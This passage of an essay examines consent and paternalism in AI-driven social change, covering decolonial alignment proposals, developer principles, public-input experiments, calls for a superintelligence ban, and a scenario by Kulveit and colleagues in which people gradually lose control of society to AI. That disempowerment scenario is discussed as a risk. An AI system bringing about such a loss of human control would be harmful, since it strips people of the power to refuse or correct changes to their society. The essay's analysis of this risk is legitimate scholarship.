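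Refusal can also hurt other people. Suppose the new technical schools can pay for their workshops only if at least 1,200 pupils enroll. The parents of 900 children want to send them there, and the parents of another 600 don't. If the 600 stay away, the 900 can't have the workshops.

This is a good reason to consider overruling the 600, but it isn't a paternalistic one, because the council would be acting for the sake of the 900 and would have to justify itself on those terms. It should first find out whether a smaller workshop would do, or whether the 900 could share one with the next town. Going ahead can also hurt other people, as when a country builds a dangerous AI system and exposes its neighbours to a risk they never accepted.

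The last objection is that nobody held a vote on electricity, the car or the smartphone, and few people think that their inventors wronged everyone. This succeeds against anyone who wants to require collective consent for every new product, which would be absurd. But most of these technologies spread because people bought them, and governments regulated them later. AI-directed social change also differs in that somebody is trying to bring about a particular way of life, whereas the inventor of the car was not trying to move everyone to the suburbs.

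Kulveit and colleagues suggest another difference. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so companies and governments still needed people to do the rest of the work, pay taxes and serve in armies. People who disliked a change could strike or refuse to cooperate. If AI could do nearly all of that work, people would lose this way of objecting after the fact, and asking them beforehand would matter more. This is a prediction about future systems, but the reasoning is sound if the prediction is right.

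### Proposals for giving people a say

Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, argue that colonial patterns of power survive in the way companies and governments develop AI. One of their many examples concerns the Māori, and others concern African Americans, Kenya and Nigeria. They want developers to replace paternalism with solidarity, which in practice would mean designing systems together with the people affected, learning from them and giving them ways to contest or reverse a system. They don't use the UN declaration or its consent standard. Designing a system together gives a community much more influence than an ordinary consultation does, but it doesn't by itself let the community refuse the system.

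Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues that when large companies align AI models, or get them to behave according to chosen values, they treat their own, mostly Western, values as universal and build them into models that nobody else can change. His main historical case is British rule in India, and he draws his alternative from Hindu ethics, in which right conduct depends heavily on context. He doesn't discuss the removal of Indigenous children or the consent standard, but he retells the story of Ekalavya, a tribal youth in the *Mahabharata* who teaches himself archery in front of a statue of a royal instructor. The instructor then demands Ekalavya's thumb as payment. Varshney uses the story to warn that open access to a model is worth little if the cost of using it is too high.

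His practical proposal is to publish models openly and let each community adjust them. A community would express its values in its own forms, including stories, and engineers would turn them into small sets of extra numbers that modify the model's behaviour. Another program would choose which set to apply in each situation.

This would give communities real control over one kind of decision. But somebody still has to say what the community's values are, and in Varshney's scheme the developer of each application could easily end up doing it. He also calls it paternalistic to argue that models with few controls are too dangerous. That criticism fits controls meant to protect users from themselves, but not controls that protect other people, such as one that stops a user from attacking a hospital. He relies on the view that openness adds negligible risk, which was a judgement about much weaker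 models than today's.

Some developers have published principles on paternalism, mainly for conversations with individual users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to point out a possible mistake but respect the user's final decision. These rules are sensible for a conversation but would not be enough for the mayor and the parents in the invented town. If the mayor is the user, respecting her decision does nothing for the parents she is overruling.

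Anthropic's document goes somewhat further, telling Claude not to help anyone gain power illegitimately and to be wary of making the world less diverse. Neither company bases its principles on Indigenous cases. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Varshney criticised that version because the communities that would use the model had no chance to debate it.

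In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. OpenAI gave ten teams grants that year to test other ways of collecting public views. In Britain, organisers have used citizens' juries, small groups of the public who hear evidence and discuss it, to find out what people think about AI. None of these exercises was modelled on Indigenous consent procedures. They show that ordinary people can give useful answers to questions about how AI should behave. But the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers, so the participants were consulted without having the power to withhold consent.

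Kulveit and colleagues do use an Indigenous example, but they use it to illustrate a loss of influence and don't discuss residential schools or the right to refuse. They observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America are flourishing in some ways, with elaborate art and stronger links between tribes, yet have little influence in the states around them. They think human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position beside a culture produced mostly by AI. People might be richer and better entertained than ever while losing control over where their society is going.

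Their scenario is especially hard to fit into a consent process because it could come about without anyone deciding on it, through millions of individually reasonable choices by companies, governments and customers. There would be no proposal to accept or refuse. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If early losses provoked a political reaction that slowed the technology down, people might get a chance to decide after all.

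The most prominent demand for public agreement concerns a single technology, superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October that scientists and other public figures wanted to prohibit it. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised their statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that they want the ban to stay until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement's website, *Statement on Superintelligence*, lists 71,390 signatures.

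Making public support a separate condition from safety implies that people could turn down superintelligence even if scientists were sure it was safe. This is close to the view that consent is owed even when the benefits are real. The signatories did not base this condition on Indigenous cases, and they did not say whose support would count or how much would be enough.

The institute's polling shows how much this matters. Hardin reports that in a national poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the present, unregulated approach. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the 95 per cent includes anyone who was undecided. His colleague Anthony Aguirre said the institute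 had asked "humanity" and that humanity found the companies' conduct unacceptable, but the poll covered only Americans.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand and extends it beyond superintelligence. It says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life "require democratic support", and that neither a company nor a government may make them by decree. This requirement would cover the invented school plan. But the declaration doesn't refer to Indigenous peoples, and its wording offers little protection to a minority. If most of the town voted to end the minority-language classes, the plan would have democratic support even though some families wanted to keep them.
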